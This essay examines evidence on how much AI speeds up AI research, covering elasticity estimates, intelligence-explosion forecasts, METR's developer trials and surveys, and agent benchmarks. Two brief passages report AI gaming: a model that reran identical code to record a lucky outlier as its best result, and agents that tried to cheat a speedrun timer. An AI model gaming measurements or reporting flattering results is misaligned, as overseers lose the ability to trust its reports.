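Suppose, for example, that the price of compute halves over several years while wages stay the same. A laboratory doubles its staff and uses 12 times as much compute for both research and training. Compute per employee rises sixfold in response to the halved price, which gives a σ of 2.58 (ln 6 / ln 2).

The input can also be measured in experiments. A frontier-sized run needs 12 times as much compute as before, at half the price, so it costs six times as much. The laboratory can still run as many as it used to, but its staff has doubled, so experiments per employee have fallen by half. Since the price of an experiment rose sixfold relative to wages, this gives a σ of 0.39 (ln 2 / ln 6). The laboratory seems to have accepted the higher price because its researchers could not do without the experiments.

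The purchases are the same in both calculations. The answer depends on whether a researcher in 2024 could learn as much from a 2016-sized experiment as a researcher in 2016 could, and the spending data do not show whether this is true. Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which version is correct.

### Problems with the data

Nearly every number in the panel involves some guesswork. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business data company, and do not separate researchers from other staff. The wage figures are most reliable for DeepMind, whose accounts cover 2014 to 2023, and for OpenAI's years as a nonprofit, 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu estimated the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, assuming that salary makes up 40 per cent of total pay. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company probably had at the time.

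Research compute has the weakest data. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu apply this ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI later estimated that most of OpenAI's compute for research and development went to experiments, so the true ratio of experiment compute to final training compute may well be above one.

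The estimate of σ is unaffected if the ratio is wrong by the same factor everywhere, because the regression's constant absorbs the error, but it is biased if the ratio changed over time. If experiments took a growing share while compute became cheaper, research compute per employee grew faster than the panel shows, and the estimate of 2.58 is too low. Whitfill and Wu warn that the error could be severe for the near-frontier version.

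If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. Once the regression holds training compute constant, "compute per employee" can vary only through the number of employees. The estimate of −0.10 therefore shows that, for a given amount of training compute, headcounts barely responded to relative prices. It provides no direct evidence on how laboratories trade researchers against experiments.

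The same problem weakens an argument against the raw-compute version. Whitfill and Wu reason that if this version were right, adding training compute as a control should not change the result. In this panel the result would probably change anyway, because the control is research compute multiplied by three.

The raw-compute estimate also effectively uses training compute. Companies did larger training runs because larger models are more capable, and they would have done so even if compute were no substitute for researchers. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that growth in training compute accounts for much of the variation in the data.

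Better software lets the same chip do more research, so the price of useful compute fell faster than rental prices. When Whitfill and Wu adjust for this as a check, their estimate of σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below the threshold of 1. Its standard error is 0.10, so σ could easily be 1.

This lower figure may also be wrong. The adjustment, as the paper describes it, changes only the price of compute, but better software also increases the quantity of useful compute. If software efficiency doubled every eight months and all the series followed steady trends, correcting both price and quantity would give a σ of around 1.5.

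Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A general advance in AI research might raise researchers' pay and let each of them use more compute, so pay and compute per researcher would rise together even if researchers and compute could not replace each other. Whitfill and Wu therefore predict each firm's relative prices from local wages for skilled workers, which they argue do not affect how AI research works. This barely changes the estimates. But with four firms in a handful of places, local wages vary little apart from a common rise over time, and for near-frontier experiments they are a borderline predictor (an F-statistic of 9.9, where the usual minimum is 10).

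The standard errors probably understate the uncertainty, because the method used to calculate them works poorly with only four firms. Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in the data, which raised the standard errors to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for near-frontier experiments. The study usefully shows how much the estimates depend on the definition of an experiment, but neither estimate should change anyone's view much.

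### The middle case

Because so little is known about σ, researchers often assume a value of 1 as a compromise. Ho and Whitfill use it for their simplest adjustment. Forethought's first report on the software intelligence explosion also assumed it, though Davidson now considers that assumption a bit optimistic.

At σ = 1, doubling AI labour on fixed compute multiplies research effort by 2^(1−γ). With a compute weight γ of two-thirds, that factor is 1.26, so it takes three doublings of labour to double research effort. The return to research on fixed hardware is therefore a third of the measured return.

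| Software progress per year | r, with growing compute | r, on fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 6× | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| 10× | 2.00 | 0.67 |

All three values are below the threshold. With OpenAI's inputs, software would have to improve about 31-fold a year to reach it, far above any estimate for leading models. If β = 1, a return of 0.32 makes each doubling of A take 60 per cent longer than the last.

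The weight matters a great deal here, although it hardly affected the original estimate of r. At a weight of one half, the values in the last column would be 0.48, 0.78 and 1.00. Forethought halves its values of r to adjust for fixed hardware, which has the same effect as a weight of one half, though it based that adjustment on judgement rather than this calculation.

### Research also takes time

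The growth equation doesn't account for time spent waiting. If λ = 0.5, a millionfold increase in research effort makes progress a thousand times as fast, so a doubling of A that used to take eight months takes about six hours. With infinitely many researchers, it takes no time. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because the copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. If ten experiments each take a week and each depends on the result of the one before, they take ten weeks in total, however many researchers and chips there are.

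A lower λ does not solve this, because it makes each additional researcher less useful but still lets the total grow without limit. Ho and Whitfill describe a different form, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the speed of progress depends on a CES combination of research effort R and the current level of software A, with the two as complements. If R suddenly becomes very large, the combination approaches a limit set by A, and adding more researchers then helps little until the software improves. For example, if the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.5 and starting values of 1, raising R to 10 increases the combination from 1 to about 1.8, and raising R to a million increases it only to about 2.

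This version is more realistic but harder to estimate, because an analyst also has to estimate the elasticity between R and A and the weight on each. These parameters would only show up clearly in data from a period when research effort grew much faster than software, and in most years on record the two grew together. Whitfill and Wu's method cannot detect the limit either, because it shows how laboratories divide a budget between compute and staff over years, not how quickly results could arrive.

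Training a new model also takes time, but Forethought argues that a laboratory can use part of each software gain to shorten the next run. If training efficiency improves 30-fold, a two-month run could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. This would use about a third of the efficiency doublings for speed. A laboratory would have good reason to do this if its models became outdated within weeks. It could also improve its existing models through better prompts, *scaffolding* (software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps) or short additional training. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. However, no laboratory has yet shown that it can keep shortening its runs while its models improve at the same pace.

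### Cheaper, smaller and better experiments

Davidson's most important reply is that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If training a model of a given capability takes half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many such experiments. Both inputs to research then rise with A, even though the hardware stays fixed. If both double, research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the threshold goes back to r = 1.

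Partial savings also help. Suppose doubling A multiplies the number of useful experiments by 2^δ. At σ = 1 and a compute weight of two-thirds, the threshold for r is 3 if δ = 0, 1.5 if δ = 0.5, and 1 if δ = 1. Even if σ is below 1, experiments can increase fast enough for an explosion as long as r is above 1/δ. The condition β < 0 in the table of thresholds applies only if better software doesn't increase the number of useful experiments.

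There is good evidence that training a model to a fixed capability takes less compute over time, since researchers measure A by this reduction. AI has already contributed a little: Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. It is less clear whether such reductions produce more *useful* experiments. A sceptic can reply that δ is 0 because researchers need to test ideas near the scale of the best current models, and a laboratory gets no more runs of that size if it uses better software to train more capable models on the same compute.

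Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were essential, software progress should already have slowed. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer of these experiments, yet he sees no sign of a slowdown. This is decent evidence against a σ near zero. It is weaker evidence against a value such as 0.7, because laboratories also hired many more researchers, who could have made up for part of the loss. Some of the measured progress may also have come from the growth in training runs, which would hide a slowdown.

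Researchers may also be able to learn more from small runs. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This shows that extrapolation can work across a large difference in compute, but OpenAI was predicting how one method would behave at a larger scale. Choosing between two methods is harder if one overtakes the other only in large runs, as Transformers overtake LSTMs.

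Whitfill and Wu also argue that a fixed ability to extrapolate, however impressive, increases the number of useful experiments once and does not change the conditions for an explosion. To sustain acceleration, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

A large AI workforce could also waste less compute. It could check every experiment for bugs before it starts, stop a run as soon as the result is clear, and compare each result with all earlier ones. The evidence for the size of this gain is opinion. Davidson cites a survey, unpublished when he wrote, in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee at their company instead of the median one. The median answer was six times. If that is roughly right, ability matters a great deal even with fixed compute, and estimates of σ based on the number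 of workers don't capture it. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and a laboratory can eliminate its existing waste only once.

Davidson's remaining replies are about the economic estimates. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would raise AI labour by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find a higher σ, and Cobb–Douglas describes long-run growth well. One explanation, which Davidson attributes to Charles Jones, is that firms cannot make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first but eventually invent ways of working that suit the larger workforce. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. The long-run pattern is well documented, but the speed of such a reorganisation is speculation.

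Research could also move to methods that need few large experiments, such as prompting and scaffolding. Davidson argues that only one of these methods has to work. The CES function models this situation poorly, because in it a shortage of any one input limits overall progress. But these methods would have to keep yielding improvements over many doublings, and they have only a short track record so far.

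In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that research will become so easy to speed up. In his experience, it is mostly looking through data, building intuitions and trying large runs on a hunch. While training the open model Tülu 3, he and his colleagues found that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steady optimisation. He also doubts that laboratories would give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of scarce compute, since most compute goes to fairly predictable gains for the next model.

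A reader who expects an explosion replied in the comments that AI able to beat people at all of AI research would, by definition, handle the messy parts too. The reader added that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance already falls 9- to 40-fold a year, so AI researchers who sped this up would soon save more compute than they used. This answers the point about budgets only if AI researchers would speed up the fall in cost substantially, which Lambert disputes. Lambert suggests checking how companies divide their compute. If extra research compute brought extremely rapid progress, companies should be giving research priority over serving customers, so a fall in research's share of compute would be evidence against an explosion. The reader accepts this as some evidence about present returns but thinks those returns could change after full automation.

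Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, despite limited compute. The later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which he wrote with Tom Houlden, gives about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. The forecasts are consistent, since a 100,000-fold gain is between four and five years of progress if effective compute normally grows about 12-fold a year.

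## Measuring how much AI speeds up human researchers

Davidson's forecasts concern AI that can do all the research itself. Before that point, AI adds to research effort largely by helping a laboratory's staff. Researchers measure this help as *uplift*, the factor by which AI tools multiply an engineer's or researcher's productivity. Published values run from about 0.8, meaning the tools made people slower, to about 4. The tools improved a great deal between the lowest and highest figures, but the studies also use "productivity" for at least four different quantities.

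### What "productivity" can mean

*Time saved* is how much sooner someone finishes a given task with AI than without it. *Volume of output* is how much people produce, measured for example in lines of code or finished programs. *Value of output* is what that work is worth to the people who wanted it. *Total research effort*, the index R in the growth model, also includes experiments and AI labour.

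A large saving on some tasks can be a small gain overall. Suppose a researcher spends 40 per cent of the time on coding, and AI makes coding four times as fast. A week's research used to consist of 0.6 weeks of other work and 0.4 weeks of coding. The coding now takes 0.1 weeks and the whole takes 0.7, so research becomes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast. If a share s of the time becomes m times as fast, the overall gain is

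1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

| Share of time spent coding | Coding 4× as fast | Coding 10× as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.43× | 1.56× | 1.67× |
| 60% | 1.82× | 2.17× | 2.5× |
| 80% | 2.5× | 3.57× | 5× |

The formula assumes that each piece of research needs as much code as before. Researchers might instead write more code, for example by building ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to build. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, the gain in the example rises from 1.43 to 4^0.4, or about 1.74, which is still far below four.

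When AI makes coding faster, people also take on work they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website in four hours of a 40-hour week. Without AI, the website would have taken 30 times as long. Measured by how long the same work would have taken without AI, the academic did 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks of work in one week. But nobody would have spent 120 hours on that website, so the week's work may be worth hardly more than usual.

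### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

The best way to measure time saved is to decide at random who may use AI on which task. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 experienced open-source developers. Their projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

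Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for the task. Defining the tasks first kept them the same whether or not AI was allowed. This matters because AI can inflate counts of output without getting more work done, for instance by writing longer code for the same purpose. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025.

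The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20 per cent. Economists had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine-learning experts 38 per cent.

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence that six did not, and no clear evidence either way on the other ten. Many of the factors that seemed to matter were specific to the setting, so the result does not show that the same tools slowed down developers elsewhere. The trial was also small, the developers reported their own working times, and only 44 per cent of them had used Cursor before.

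Anthropic has since released several generations of stronger models, so the 19 per cent slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is harder to dismiss, because they did the work themselves, with their screens recorded, and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure.

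### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February with a warning that they were unreliable.

Returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. These are speedups of about 1.22× and 1.04×, and both intervals include no effect.

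The main problem was that developers had become less willing to work without AI. More of them refused to join a study that would require them to do half their work without it. Among those who joined, between 30 and 50 per cent said they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

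A trial will underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take nine hours each and three take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31 per cent. If the developer submits only the first seven, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of only 10 per cent.

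METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work for the sake of the experiment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the tasks that turn out to be longest, the tasks they do finish will make work without AI look faster than it is.

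An *agent* is an AI system that works through a task in many steps without waiting for instructions. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did something else while one was working, and then found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slow, but counting only the minutes spent giving instructions may leave out time lost in switching between tasks.

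METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. The lower-bound claim is convincing for the missing people and tasks, since both omissions hide gains. But the timing errors could bias the estimates in either direction, and METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change. Randomly assigning developers, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI for the whole study would stop them from holding tasks back. But it would drive away even more of the developers who refuse to work without AI, and it would need a larger sample to detect the same effect.

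### Asking the people who use the tools

Surveys can ask people how much AI helps them without requiring them to work without it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. To measure value, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value of their work depended on AI.

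The median answers to these questions ranged from 1.4× to 2×, while the median for speed was 3×. METR had expected the figure for speed to be higher than the others, for the reason given in the website example. Asked in one question about different dates, the median respondent estimated a gain in value of 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and expected 2.5× for March 2027.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. Two of the questions on value should have produced nearly the same answer but did not. METR's own staff gave lower values than any other group, and METR weakly favours the explanation that knowing about the 2025 trial had made them more realistic. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions.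 It was confident that the two whose work was public had overstated their gains.

The 2025 trial gives a rough way to correct the survey's results. Developers in the trial believed that AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they were actually 0.84 times as fast with it, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the same error applied to the survey, the true gain in value would be between 0.94× and 1.34×. There is no good reason to expect exactly the same error, because the survey involved different people and better tools, and asked about value instead of time. But the calculation shows that people could report a gain of 1.4× even if AI gave them no gain at all.

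Anthropic reported a larger gain in its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company asked technical staff how much the model raised their productivity compared with having no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4×. According to METR, the survey was a Slack poll of 130 people.

Anthropic takes the result seriously and calls it consistent with its own experience of the model. But it disputes that research as a whole went four times as fast, because promising ideas still need compute for testing at scale. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

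A separate survey of 18 people at Anthropic suggests such answers are not very stable. One respondent thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspects these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as happened with the previous model.

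*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, says that outsiders cannot tell what the 4× means. It could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which would help much less because people get in one another's way. Or it could mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a weaker claim still, since some of those tasks were worth doing only because AI made them quick.

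The post's author thinks a 4× speedup is very unlikely if it means everyone working 4× faster, and guesses about 1.55×, with low confidence. The author also thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question carefully would answer closer to 1.5× than to 4×. That is an outsider's impression, and a better survey could easily change it. Cunningham and colleagues also call the 4× figure very likely an overestimate, though they use it in a calculation of their own.

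### Counting what developers produce

Company records avoid both faulty memory and refusals. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The target was the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that someone normally checks before they become part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

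The number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this growth might have happened without AI, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. The estimated effect depends heavily on how they made this comparison.

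| Comparison | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| April 2026 with early 2025, unadjusted | 2.09× |
| Same developers before and after adopting AI, at the usage of April 2026 | 1.72× |
| The same, after removing changes common to the whole company in each month | 1.46× |
| Average effect of adoption, judged only against colleagues who had not yet adopted AI | 1.14× and 1.18× |

He et al. prefer the estimate of 1.46×. The last row comes from two methods that economists designed for cases where people adopt something at different times, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He et al. argue that these methods are too strict here, because they count the company-wide rise of early 2026 as an effect of the date rather than of AI. This is a reasonable argument, since the effect seems to grow with use, but the estimates still span a wide range.

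People may also split their work into smaller pull requests to meet a public target, so He and colleagues checked for this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers therefore seem to have produced more code, but none of the checks measured how much the additional code achieved.

Reviewing became the bottleneck, as the company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews took over much of the work. The rate at which developers had to undo changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would miss problems that take months to appear.

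Researchers who look beyond a single company can follow code further towards its users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with data on their use of AI. They matched AI users with similar developers and measured the change in *commits*, the changes that a developer saves to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain reached 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own.

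The gain shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that the same developers started only 50 per cent more projects and issued 30 per cent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use. The estimated uplift would therefore be 2.8× if measured by commits but 1.3× if measured by releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links. People still have to do some of the steps between writing code and shipping it, and those steps hold up the rest. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. If AI and human effort had equal weights in the CES formula from the previous section, unlimited AI effort would raise output by only about 26 per cent. This elasticity is a different quantity from the one between researchers and experimental compute.

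Some of the gap may close with time. Releases come after commits, so the newest tools may not yet have had their full effect on releases. Companies can also reorganise the steps that people still do, as the company in He and colleagues' study did with reviewing. Apps are also a harsh test because their makers compete for users' limited attention, whereas a laboratory that runs twice as many useful experiments does not have to find twice as many customers for them.

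### Whether these developers resemble laboratory researchers

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff are the only part of this evidence that comes from inside a frontier laboratory. Laboratory staff may well gain more from AI than other developers, because they can use models that outsiders cannot, such as Mythos Preview, and probably have more practice. METR's survey found that people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains.

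AI laboratories' code may also suit AI better than the code in METR's first trial. At the company in He and colleagues' study, adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. METR's first trial took place entirely in mature projects, whose developers knew the code extremely well and had to meet high standards. Much of a laboratory's research code is newer, and some of it only has to work for one experiment. An average speedup can also understate AI's effect on progress if a few researchers make most of the important discoveries and AI helps them more than it helps others.

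Much of a researcher's work is not writing code to a clear specification. Anthropic's staff said Mythos Preview's main weaknesses were managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding priorities, taste, checking its own work, following instructions and judging evidence. Most of these matter more in research than in ordinary software development. In one case Anthropic describes, the model was supposed to make some code run faster. It went on to run about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as its new best result. A researcher who has to catch such mistakes loses some of the time that AI saved.

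He and colleagues describe their company as close to an ideal case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and strong encouragement from its leaders. They therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound for the software industry. That bound need not apply to AI laboratories, which may offer equally good conditions.

Activity in public code repositories would be an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up work inside a laboratory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public repositories of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, 17 per cent of pull requests had detectable traces of AI. At He and colleagues' company, the share that the company itself labelled as AI-written had reached about 90 per cent. Many uses of AI leave no trace, and laboratories keep their most important code private,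 so the difference does not show that AI developers use AI less.

Data on open-source and commercial developers are therefore a reasonable guide to how much AI speeds up the engineering part of AI research, but a poor guide to how much it speeds up choosing experiments and interpreting results. In the formula at the start of this section, these data help to estimate m, the gain in coding speed, but the share s has to come from records of how laboratory staff spend their time. If AI also speeds up reading, planning or analysis, each needs its own estimate.

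### From uplift to research effort

Even a perfect measurement of staff uplift would not give the growth of R, because staff are only one input. Redwood Research's post converts staff speed into research speed using a simple Cobb–Douglas function, with a weight of 0.55 for staff speed and 0.45 for experimental compute. If staff become four times as fast and compute stays the same, research becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. The post attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which the calculation assumes AI does not speed up. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast.

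The exponent on labour is a guess, and according to the post, anything from 0.3 to 0.7 is somewhat plausible. The table repeats the calculation with other values, including one-third, which follows from Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI.

| Weight of labour | Research speed at 4× uplift | Overall progress at 4× uplift | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.6× | 2.1× | 3.7× |
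| 0.55 | 2.1× | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 0.33 | 1.6× | 1.4× | 16× |
| 0.25 | 1.4× | 1.3× | 39× |

Anthropic estimates that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40×. In this formula, that implies a labour weight of about 0.25, which is lower than OpenAI's budget suggests and less than half of Redwood Research's guess. Redwood is very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate if "uplift" means that everyone works faster at everything. The two organisations may define uplift differently, and Anthropic has not published the model behind its estimate. With Redwood's guess of 1.55× and a weight of 0.55, overall progress would be only about 18 per cent faster than without AI.

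A growth model also needs an estimate of how research effort changes as AI improves. Comparing today's AI with no AI does not provide one. Suppose two laboratories adopt a model that scores ten points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In one, uplift rises from 3× to 3.3×, and in the other from 1.2× to 1.8×. The first laboratory still gets more help from AI, but the new model makes its staff only 10 per cent more productive, compared with 50 per cent in the second. The feedback loop is therefore stronger in the second laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues define the missing quantity as the research effort that one extra unit of capability adds, and point out that uplift studies do not report it.

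METR's survey comes closest, since the median answer rose from 1.3× to 2× in a year, an increase of 54 per cent. But respondents had to remember the earlier value, and as models improved, people also gained experience and used AI far more. At He and colleagues' company, spending on the coding agent Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Part of any gain in output came from buying more AI labour, which is a separate input in the growth model.

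He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of new models from the effect of practice by looking for a jump in output after each of three model releases. As a check, they looked for the same jump after an invented release in August 2025, when no new model had come out. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they concluded that they could not use their data to isolate the contribution of better models.

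Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial to measure the benefit of more capable AI. A laboratory could, for example, give some engineers its newest model and others the previous one, with the same budget for running the models. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the trial would probably suffer less from the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. It could still measure only how much AI helps people, not the research that AI does without them.

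## Testing AI systems that do research on their own

An AI agent can also work on a research problem alone, and researchers mostly test this ability with benchmarks. The agent gets a well-defined problem, some compute and a time limit, and a program scores the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many such tests. MLE-Bench tests agents on 75 machine-learning competitions, PostTrainBench tests them on post-training small language models, and RE-Bench tests them on seven research-engineering problems that human experts have also attempted under time limits.

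Automatic scoring makes these tests cheap and repeatable, but the scores are hard to convert into research effort. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes AIRS-Bench, which gives an agent 24 hours on one GPU and no starting code. The worst result by any agent counts as 0 and the best published result as 1. A score of 0.5 is somewhere between the two, but doesn't show how long a person would need to do as well. Most benchmarks of AI research either have no human baseline or record only what people achieved after 8 or 40 hours.

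Small differences between agents may also be noise. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found that the gaps between the leading agents on FML-Bench, a set of 18 machine-learning tasks, were small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

The tasks also tend to be simpler than the work in an AI laboratory. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a new benchmark in which agents build many parts of an AI system, rates earlier benchmarks on whether their tasks involve integrated systems with realistic workloads. Neither RE-Bench nor PostTrainBench gets full marks, though developers of a new benchmark have a reason to look for gaps in older ones.

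### A 52-fold speedup and what it leaves out

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

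This is a large improvement in under a year, and the comparison between models is fair because they all start from the same code. But Anthropic warns against reading Mythos Preview's 52-fold result as a real-world training speedup, because the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

Two other results show how much the speedup depends on the starting code. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) mention an agent that made a graph calculation 142 times as fast by replacing plain Python with a standard library of fast routines. Any laboratory would already have done this. Google's AlphaEvolve sped up a heavily used piece of Gemini's training code by 23 per cent. If this accounts for the whole 1 per cent cut in training time that AlphaEvolve achieved, that code took up only about a twentieth of the training run.

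Agents have also done well on a problem closer to real research. Anthropic asked them to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

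### How much human work an agent replaces

In July 2026, METR tested agents on code that people had already worked hard to improve. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR wanted to find what it calls the agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget.

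METR first estimated what people's improvements cost. Two leading contributors said they had spent about 142 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8 per cent faster. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion, and scaled these estimates up because they were lower than the contributors' own. This gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent increase in training speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

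That price applies to the period since January 2025. In the first months, when contributors could still import well-known techniques, a 1 per cent gain cost only about $200. The same percentage gain can therefore replace either a little over an hour or two full days of human work, depending on how much others have already done.

METR then ran six models once each, starting from a version of the code that trained in about 86 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR kept the timer and the final check out of the agents' reach because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the test.

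It then timed the claimed improvements again, at least 40 times each. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final speedup of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1 per cent. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 of labour would have bought a speedup of about 4 per cent.

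The newer models kept finding improvements as their spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget added only about the same amount. People's gains grew roughly in proportion to their hours, so people overtook the agents. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs, and a cheaper setup could have reached the same speedups. This would not change the horizon much, because an agent that never gets past 1.5 per cent falls behind a person with $3,750 to spend, regardless of what the agent spent.

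The estimate depends much more on the price of human work, as METR's own check shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

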